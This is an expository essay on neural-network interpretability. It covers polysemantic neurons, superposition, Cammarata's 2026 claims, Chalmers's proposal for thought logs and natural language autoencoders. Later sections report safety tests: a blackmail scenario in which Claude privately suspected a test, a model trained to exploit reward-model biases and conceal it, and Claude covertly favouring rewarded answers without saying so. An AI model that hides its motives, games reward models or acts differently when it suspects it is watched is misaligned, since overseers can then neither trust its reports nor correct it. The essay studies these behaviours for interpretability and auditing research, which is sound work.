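Much of what made the addition case convincing is missing in a large model. Nanda and colleagues knew in advance what the network computed and could check all 12,769 inputs. Nobody can list every prompt to a language model, or write down the correct response to most of them. Most neurons in the addition network used a single frequency, while neurons in larger networks often respond to several unrelated things. Nanda and colleagues also warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task that a single circuit solves, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. Some researchers have since given up full reverse engineering as a goal.

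Approximation errors also limit the proofs. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product of several matrices with little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error grew by orders of magnitude and the guarantee became useless. In practice such errors mostly don't combine this way, but there may be no short explanation of why not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard scaling these proofs to much larger models as an open problem.

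Exhaustive searches for circuits are also infeasible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require circuits to be minimal, because finding minimal ones is computationally intractable. Researchers use approximate searches instead, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can substantially change the results.

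Méloux and colleagues left open whether their problem would carry over to large models, and recent work suggests that it does in some form. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. Roughly, a large network has so many parts that different subsets contribute nearly the same total, and if the winning answer leads by a comfortable margin, small differences in the total don't change it. "Faithful" here means that a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, so the proof doesn't rule out a single mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

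How much this matters depends on whether the alternative circuits do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which covers models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits with different structures implemented identical functions. This would make the multiplicity fairly harmless, like having several wiring diagrams for one machine. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Both results may be correct, because the first study varied the inputs and the second varied seven choices an analyst has to make. If they are, anyone who publishes a circuit for a large model needs to show both that it reproduces the model's output and that it holds up under other reasonable choices of method.

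## A neuron that responds to cats and cars, explained by what it represents

The neurons in the addition network were fairly easy to describe, but those in networks that classify photographs seemed harder to describe. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In*, a study of the image network InceptionV1. Many of the network's neurons responded to recognisable things, such as curves or dog heads. But neuron 55 in layer 4e responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

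What is being explained here is the job of one neuron, which is narrower than the general ability in the addition case. The audience is again researchers who can inspect the network, and they want to know what the neuron represents. One of their main tools was feature visualisation, in which a program gradually changes the pixels of an image until a chosen neuron's activation is as high as possible. For 4e:55, this produced cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the interpretation most researchers accepted, that no feature common to cats and cars explains the response. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

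### Packing five concepts into two neurons

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a combination of activations, so that unrelated concepts end up sharing neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. One way to do this is to space the concepts evenly around a circle and use each one's coordinates as the activations of neurons A and B (which can be negative in this example):

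| Concept | Angle | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 36° | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Apple | 108° | −0.31 | 0.95 |
| Shoe | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tree | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| Car | 324° | 0.81 | −0.59 |

Neuron A has the same activation for a cat as for a car, so anyone who watched only neuron A would report a cat-and-car neuron. Neuron B has different activations for the two. Later parts of the network can check for a concept by multiplying the two neurons' activations by the values in that concept's row and adding the results. If the picture shows only a cat, this gives 1 for cat, 0.31 for apple and car, and −0.81 for shoe and tree, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the cat. But if the picture shows a cat and a shoe, and the activations for each add together, cat and shoe score only 0.19 each, while apple, which isn't in the picture, scores 0.62. Superposition therefore works well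 only for concepts that rarely occur together.

If 4e:55 is like neuron A, it represents nothing on its own. The pairing of cats with cars would also be accidental, because swapping the rows for car and tree would work equally well.

But a neuron can respond to both cats and cars without any packing. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, there are enough neurons for all the concepts, but the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose there are only two concepts, with cat stored as (0.71, 0.71) and car as (0.71, −0.71). Neuron A again responds equally to both, but now a check for cats gives 1 for a cat and exactly 0 for a car.

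The superposition hypothesis led many researchers to stop studying individual neurons. Anthropic (2022) wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to clean features. Anthropic (2023) cited the cat-and-car neuron to show that neurons are the wrong unit to study. The main alternative was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active components that people can try to label. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 itself and split some of its polysemantic neurons into parts with more unified responses.

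Attempts to label neurons directly had gone badly. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older language model GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

### The shape that cats and cars share

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, withdrew the reading he had helped establish. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presented as a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition.

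DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, says he now thinks 4e:55 detects a sharp V that opens outwards. Cat faces and car fronts both contain this shape. The label "cat or car" does not predict the neuron's other responses. Fox faces, some flames and some rising jets of water also contain the V and activate the neuron, while rounded shapes tend to suppress it.

According to Cammarata, the old visualisations hid the shape behind animal features. InceptionV1's training images included a great many cats and dogs. A program that maximises a neuron's activation will add whiskers and fur if they raise it even slightly, so researchers see an animal. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team changed the method in two ways. They made the program follow the route by which real photographs activate the neuron, and they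 studied what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing "car" among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it, as in the five-concept example. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he never saw another circuit like it. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object directly facing the camera.

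Cammarata also ran experiments, because reinterpreting two examples would not show that networks in general are interpretable. When he first studied InceptionV1, he found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With a more modern architecture and the same training data and model size, he judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated concepts.

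He then cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron when they run short of neurons, that should have happened here. Instead, as 高 describes the result, one neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered many kinds of circle. This is good evidence against packing in that layer, but weaker evidence about superposition in general, because curves appear in nearly every photograph and the hypothesis is about concepts that seldom appear together.

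Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern, extends to a related one, and then extends again from there. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found a related confusion in the standard measures of superposition. A neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside may be responding to the word "bank", but the measures count this as two concepts packed together.

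For language models, Cammarata counts what a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations do separately, and calls these its two poles. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures can't be compared with the 1.7% from 2023 to measure progress, because the models, tools and standards all differ. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as "one thing".

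### A hunch, or a result

People are good at finding something in common between any two pictures, so a neuron's label can seem plausible without being correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The number of neurons that people can label therefore means little unless a test could show the labels to be wrong.

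Cammarata's team tested some of these descriptions. An AI agent described a neuron, and a second agent, without access to the neuron's activations, used the description to write new text that should activate it. DeepTech深科技 reports that in a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, among the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the new examples strongly activated the neuron, compared with 11% of the counterexamples, which were close in meaning to the real ones. A label invented to fit a few unrelated examples would probably do much worse.

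Several researchers were still unimpressed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on the addition network, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He does not regard the findings as a full solution and thinks it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

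Potts's complaint was stronger in October than a month later. On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata as a co-author. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons. They asked whether a few strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect, whether each neuron has only a few roles, and whether a short description can predict when a neuron fires.

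Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. To find a neuron's roles, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the rest. The descriptions distinguished passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

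The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because a neuron for Colorado will seldom fire on random text, so a vague description such as "American places" might score almost as well. The earlier test was harder because it used close counterexamples. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which is more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

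inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the finding about strong activations on 23 open models. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even in Goodfire's own model the share was higher than the published 7.8% once inneratom-ai counted a group of neurons that is always active and that Goodfire had left alone. It came to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% with a better way of ranking the neurons.

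Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* what text the descriptions had to predict. People want interpretability largely to anticipate behaviour they haven't yet seen, so the descriptions should also hold up on gibberish, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to break its safety training.

### What goes in and what comes out

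The other follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came from Anthropic's Fellows Program on 23 November. It examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. To translate these lists into words, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a tool that shows which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers.

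One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a good modern counterpart to 4e:55. It contributes "John" to the answer in two seemingly unrelated cases: when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap used this approach to revisit three objections to studying neurons. The most familiar is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, although others had objected that the same concept might look different in each layer. They confirmed the third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons. It usually took changes to many neurons to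 make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for things related to the fact.

Other evidence on whether neurons are the right unit is mixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, descriptions of single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than descriptions of certain combinations of activations. That result may not hold for current models, because AlexNet, like InceptionV1, lacks the newer architectural features that Cammarata credits with making networks legible.

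### What makes a label correct

All of these studies assume there is a fact about what a neuron represents. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* questions this with the example of the word "gate". Speakers of a language with separate words for pedestrian and vehicle gates might think the English word has two meanings. If the number of jobs a neuron has also depends on the observer's vocabulary, "V shape" may seem better than "cat or car" only because English happens to have a phrase for it.

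The philosopher Jacqueline Harding offers a stricter standard in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She wrote about language models, but her three criteria apply equally well here. Activations represent a property of the input if:

- *Information:* they carry information about the property. Researchers can test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the property from the activations.
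- *Use:* the network uses that information to do its task. If so, removing the information should make the network do worse.
- *Misrepresentation:* they can be wrong about the property. If researchers change the activations so that they indicate a property the input lacks, the network should behave as if the input had it.

Information alone does little to establish what 4e:55 represents. Its activation carries information about V shapes, but also about cats, cars and "cat or car", since cats and cars tend to have V shapes. "V shape" is a better label because it also covers the foxes and flames. The label would be wrong if the neuron stayed inactive for a V with no animal or car around it, or responded just as strongly to a cat drawn without any sharp V.

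It is harder to establish how the network uses the neuron. Cammarata examined the neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons, which are relevant evidence but don't show how much the network depends on the neuron. A direct test would be to switch the neuron off and measure which classifications get worse. Errors only on cats and cars would favour the old label, while errors spread over foxes, fireboats and other pointed things would favour the new one.

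Under the third criterion, the choice of label matters because it determines when the neuron is wrong. Suppose a flame activates the neuron. This is an error if the neuron represents "cat or car", but correct if it represents a V shape. If it represented "whatever activates it", it could never be wrong, so by Harding's standard it would represent nothing. It is also unclear how to run her test for V shapes. Researchers could force the neuron to activate while the network processes a picture of a ball, but InceptionV1 only outputs object categories, and "V" isn't one of them. They would have to look for the effect in later neurons that use the shape.

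Philosophers have long argued about a similar case in frogs. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond to small dark moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, which the frog snaps at, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. So the fibres might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which, because where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, a frog that detects one also detects the other, and selection favours both kinds of detection equally.

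Ruth Millikan argues that what the signal represents depends on the systems that use it. Snapping has helped frogs survive only when it brought them food, so on her view the signal represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food. Karen Neander argues that the content depends on what the visual system has the function of responding to, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view, the frog sees the pellet correctly but eats something that isn't food.

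For 4e:55, training takes the place of natural selection. It shaped the neuron because the neuron helped the network name objects in photographs, and no one rewarded the network for finding V shapes. A view like Millikan's would therefore favour labelling the neuron by the objects it helps identify, while a view like Neander's would favour "V shape". The two views divide in the same way over the neuron that adds "John". Its inputs mix computing and scripture, but the parts of the network that use its output get a single name.

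Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over those who study frogs, because they can separate the candidates for what a neuron represents at will. They can show the network a V without a cat, or train a new copy on photographs in which cats have no pointed features. These experiments can reveal what activates a neuron and what depends on it. If the two differ, there may be no further fact about which of them the neuron *really* represents, and a careful label would give both. But that would not support the old reading, on which cats and cars share the neuron for no reason.

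### Whether labels for every neuron would be enough

Suppose Cammarata is right, and researchers could correctly label every neuron in a large model. *Curve Detectors*, an article from the original InceptionV1 project, expresses the hope that this would open a path to reverse engineering whole networks, provided the connections between neurons also formed meaningful circuits.

The addition network shows why the condition matters. A label such as "uses frequency 14" is correct for many of its neurons, but one could label all 512 this way without learning how the network adds. The trigonometric identities that connect one step to the next explain that. In a language model, much of the computation also happens in attention, which moves information between words and which labels on MLP neurons don't describe. Knowing what each part responds to therefore leaves most of the computation unexplained,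 which may be why Cammarata can find a function for 90% of neuron poles while Hilton says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside.

The number of neurons is a further obstacle. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to keep its predictions nearly unchanged on each token, and a person reading one label a second would take 79 hours to read them all. Explaining a single answer doesn't require reading every label. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces which neurons affected a particular output, and Goodfire had AI agents examine as many as 100,000 such traces. The agents can summarise what they find, but someone then has to check that both the summary and the labels are faithful.

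Labels could still be useful without fully explaining the system. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does. But a neuron labeled "deception" may fire because the model is deceiving someone or because it is reading a spy novel. Telling these apart requires an account of what the whole system believes and is trying to do, which a list of its parts doesn't provide.

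## A proposal to log an AI system's beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers cannot tell what an AI system believes or wants just by identifying the concepts that are active in it. Suppose researchers find that "kill" and "humans" are active in a language model. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell which, they would have to know how the concepts combine into a proposition, something that can be true or false.

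Explaining an AI system also requires knowing its attitude to the propositions it represents. A bank's model might represent that people from a certain group are often refused loans. It might believe this as a fact about past lending, have it as a goal, give it a probability of 30%, or suppose it to work out what would follow. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, and a regulator would care a great deal which of them the model had. Chalmers proposes to explain AI systems by finding their propositional attitudes, and calls the project propositional interpretability. People already explain each other this way. A woman crosses the road because she wants coffee and believes the café on the other side is open, and neither state would explain much without the other.

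### What the log would contain

Chalmers sets researchers the challenge of building a thought logging system. It would take the computational facts about an AI system as input and produce a running list of its attitudes. His simplest example, slightly adapted here, is a log for a system playing chess:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgement (credence 0.8) | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
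| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

A credence is a degree of belief, so here the system gives the plan an 80% chance of working. The log gives a reason for the move. A list of active concepts such as "queen", "f8" and "win" would not give one, because the same concepts might be active if the system were worried about its opponent's queen.

A complete log is probably impossible. Anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and one could generate endless further beliefs this way. Chalmers therefore separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and weights would encode the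 dispositional ones. A log could stay finite by recording only occurrent attitudes, or only the attitudes that someone searches for.

An ideal log would also link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that produced it, which Chalmers calls reason logging, and to the internal mechanisms responsible for it. Without these links, the chess log lists four entries in a plausible order but doesn't show that the system chose the move *because* it expected to win.

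Many people doubt that AI systems have minds, and Chalmers doesn't want the project to wait until they agree. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70, though few people think it believes or wants anything. He calls states like these generalised propositional attitudes. They can also have contents that aren't structured like sentences, such as a mouse's internal map of its surroundings. Using such a broad category makes the log easier to defend, but it also means that an entry marked "goal" might imply no more about a language model's mind than about a thermostat's.

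### Interpreting Karl

The project is older than language models. In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, using only the stranger's behaviour. He called this task radical interpretation. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who had every physical fact about a subject called Karl, including the facts about his brain. Lewis asked how the interpreter could work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means.

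Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task, since nobody knows a person in such detail. Chalmers points out that researchers come close to knowing an AI system that well. They can read every weight and activation, and rerun the system under different conditions. In his version of the problem, the interpreter starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

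Someone with all these facts would still need a theory of how those facts determine the system's attitudes. Most theories appeal to the information a state carries or to how the system uses it, which are also the first two of Harding's criteria for representation. Chalmers thinks neither is enough. Theories based on information work well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle those concepts better, but often can't settle which of several possible contents a state has. Chalmers hopes for partial theories that cover some systems or some attitudes, and expects the work to take decades.

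### What probes and sparse autoencoders can supply

The best-known evidence that a probe can find something like a belief comes from work on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When Li and colleagues changed the activations so that a black tile became a white one, the model produced moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers thinks this is a fairly strong case that the model had an attitude with the content "there is a black tile on e4".

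Probes would still make a poor log. Each one looks for a single proposition that a researcher has chosen beforehand, so it can't reveal beliefs the researcher didn't think to look for. Training it requires examples for which the researcher already knows the truth, which is easy in Othello but hard in most realistic cases. It is also unclear how to extend probes from belief-like states to goals. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that partly solves the first problem. One of their probes finds names, another finds countries, and a third identifies which name the model has bound to which country, giving propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Researchers still have to choose the kinds of proposition in advance.

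Sparse autoencoders have nearly the opposite strengths. In 2024 Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 were active at a time, and nobody had to specify what they should stand for. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. But a record of which units are active is a log of concepts. Chalmers rules out a separate unit for every proposition, and it isn't obvious that the units encode attitudes such as goals.

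Some units may not stand for concepts. One was active when Claude flattered its users, but it may not have stood for the concept of sycophancy, since people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy. A log entry of "sycophancy" would not show whether Claude had the goal of flattering anyone. Some models write step-by-step text in whole sentences before answering, but this text can be inaccurate about how the model reached its answer.

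### Turning activations into English

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that comes closer to a thought log than any of these. It describes a model's activations in whole sentences, without anyone choosing their topics beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two modified copies of the language model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

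The researchers take the activation at one point in a text, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The first copy, called the activation verbalizer, receives this list of numbers where it would normally receive a word, and generates a few short paragraphs of English. The second copy, the activation reconstructor, receives only the English and has to produce the original numbers. If *h* is the activation, *z* the English text and AR(*z*) the reconstruction, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

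‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original list of numbers and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns from this error directly, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning higher rewards for texts that lead to better reconstructions. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

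Nothing in the formula requires the text to be readable or true. When the researchers started training from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on analyses of many text snippets, each about 150 to 200 words long. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these analyses when asked what a language model must be "thinking about" where the snippet broke off, so they were guesses. The verbalizer's English is readable partly because it learned from these guesses, and a penalty then kept it from drifting too far from their style.

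The method has already helped to explain some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the model used any, which suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for a cause and found training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The explanation here covers one odd habit and is meant for the developers who want to fix it. The faulty examples are good evidence that it was roughly right, because they exist whether or not the verbalizer is reliable.

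### Suspicions that Claude did not voice

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. One of Anthropic's tests examines whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and nothing it wrote mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's output included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If Claude did believe that, its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation.

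Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, reports that the method found signs of such suspicion in 16% of runs of a destructive-coding test, although Claude never expressed any. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

Nobody can look up what Claude really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements changed when the belief should have changed. They did this in three ways:

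- *Tests against real use.* They sampled 50 points from each transcript and counted it as suspicious if the text for any of them mentioned a test. Even 4% of Anthropic's own coding sessions met this standard, and both of the flagged sessions were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these Claude never voiced suspicion.
- *Steering.* They took the difference between Claude's activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and for a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference during a test raised the measured suspicion, and subtracting it lowered it.
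- *More realistic prompts.* Claude rewrote the tests to look like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 points, and they are not probabilities that Claude assigned to being tested. In the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the method detected it, and the method found no sign of suspicion even at the points next to those statements. This is a problem for a thought log, which should record suspicion that the model has just written down.

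Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the checks found a state that differs between tests and real use, but deny that they show this state is the belief "I am being tested". A state that tracked artificial wording, or the format of benchmark questions, would have produced the same results in all three checks. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need prompts that look artificial but plainly aren't tests, and natural-looking prompts that Claude has good reason to think are tests.

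An experiment with a known answer gives somewhat firmer support. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because fabricated documents in its training data listed this among 52 things that reward models score highly. AI auditors with the new method uncovered this motive in 12–15% of attempts, without access to the training data. Auditors with other tools did so in less than 3% of attempts. But the verbalizer was built from the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fabricated documents, and some of its output may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations it was given.

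### The false statements

The verbalizer's texts contain many statements about the model's input. These are easy to check against the original, and many are false. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were right more often than those about names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring points. They recommend reading the texts for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

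The researchers expected further training to reduce the false statements, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reran the training on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. In each of the four versions that Anthropic had released for open models, they also found that the passage contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the statements. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The text generated for it gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, which are all wrong but partly resemble the real surname. Such near misses could plausibly help the reconstructor.

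More than a quarter of what the method finds may be useful, despite the 75% figure. A separate language model given only the verbalizer's text could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues compared the statements only with the passage, so a correct statement about what the model predicted would come next could count as unsupported.

One way to reduce the errors is to reward true statements directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this for a short period at the end of training, using a language model as the judge, and substantially improved accuracy. When they did it throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. In both cases, the judge could only reward statements it could verify, and it could not verify statements about what the model believed.

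### Whether a good reconstruction shows that the text is true

Šekrst and Geld think the false statements follow from what the training rewards. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that identifies it, but that text need not correctly describe what the activation does. They imagine a text with two claims, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all that the reconstructor needs. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to shift the rebuilt activation.

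Experiments suggest that you can't use a high reconstruction score to tell a sensible verbalizer from an absurd one. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version for the model Qwen2.5-7B whose initial training used only implausible statements. After the usual further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal versions, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar finding by Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. His system's descriptions could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

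The score can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that always has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that correctly narrows this down to "left or right" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and left and right average to zero, so its expected squared error is 2 whichever direction it predicts, the same as without the text.

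Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial reply. When they deleted individual statements from the texts, removing a true one damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so the score seems to favour truth a little. Šekrst and Geld answer that removing a false statement related to the passage also did more damage than removing an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewarded closeness. All the deleted statements also concerned the passage, and none concerned what the model was thinking. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) treats whether a statement is true and whether the reconstruction depends on it as separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other.

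Interventions are better evidence because they test a text against what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the text to replace the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit". The steering worked as intended about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

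In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but Claude's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. They took this as evidence that the text had captured a belief that came before the choice. Šekrst and Geld agree that the state influenced the choice, but point out that steering would have had the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or merely a disposition to give even numbers.

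If steering had made no difference, that would have been evidence against the entry "believes that even numbers are rewarded". It did make a difference, which supports the part about even numbers and rewards. But the result is little evidence for or against the word "believes", which is what a thought log was meant to add to a log of concepts. Šekrst and Geld also note that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour such as rhyming. For a hidden goal in a model already in use, nobody has a planted answer to compare with the text.

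### Whether language models have beliefs at all

A thought log would be pointless if language models merely shuffled words. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that they have robust internal representations of the world, and support this by going through five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation:

- *Information.* The internal states must carry information about the world, as the Othello probes indicate.
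- *Causal power.* The states must affect what the system does. Changing the tile on e4 changed the model's moves.
- *Sensible reasoning.* The effects must resemble ordinary reasoning. The Othello model played equally well in a quarter of the game's possibilities that the researchers had left out of its training, so it could not have memorised its moves there.
- *Matching structure.* Relations among the states must mirror relations in the world. Probes on Llama 2, which learned only from text, recovered an arrangement of place names that closely matches a map.
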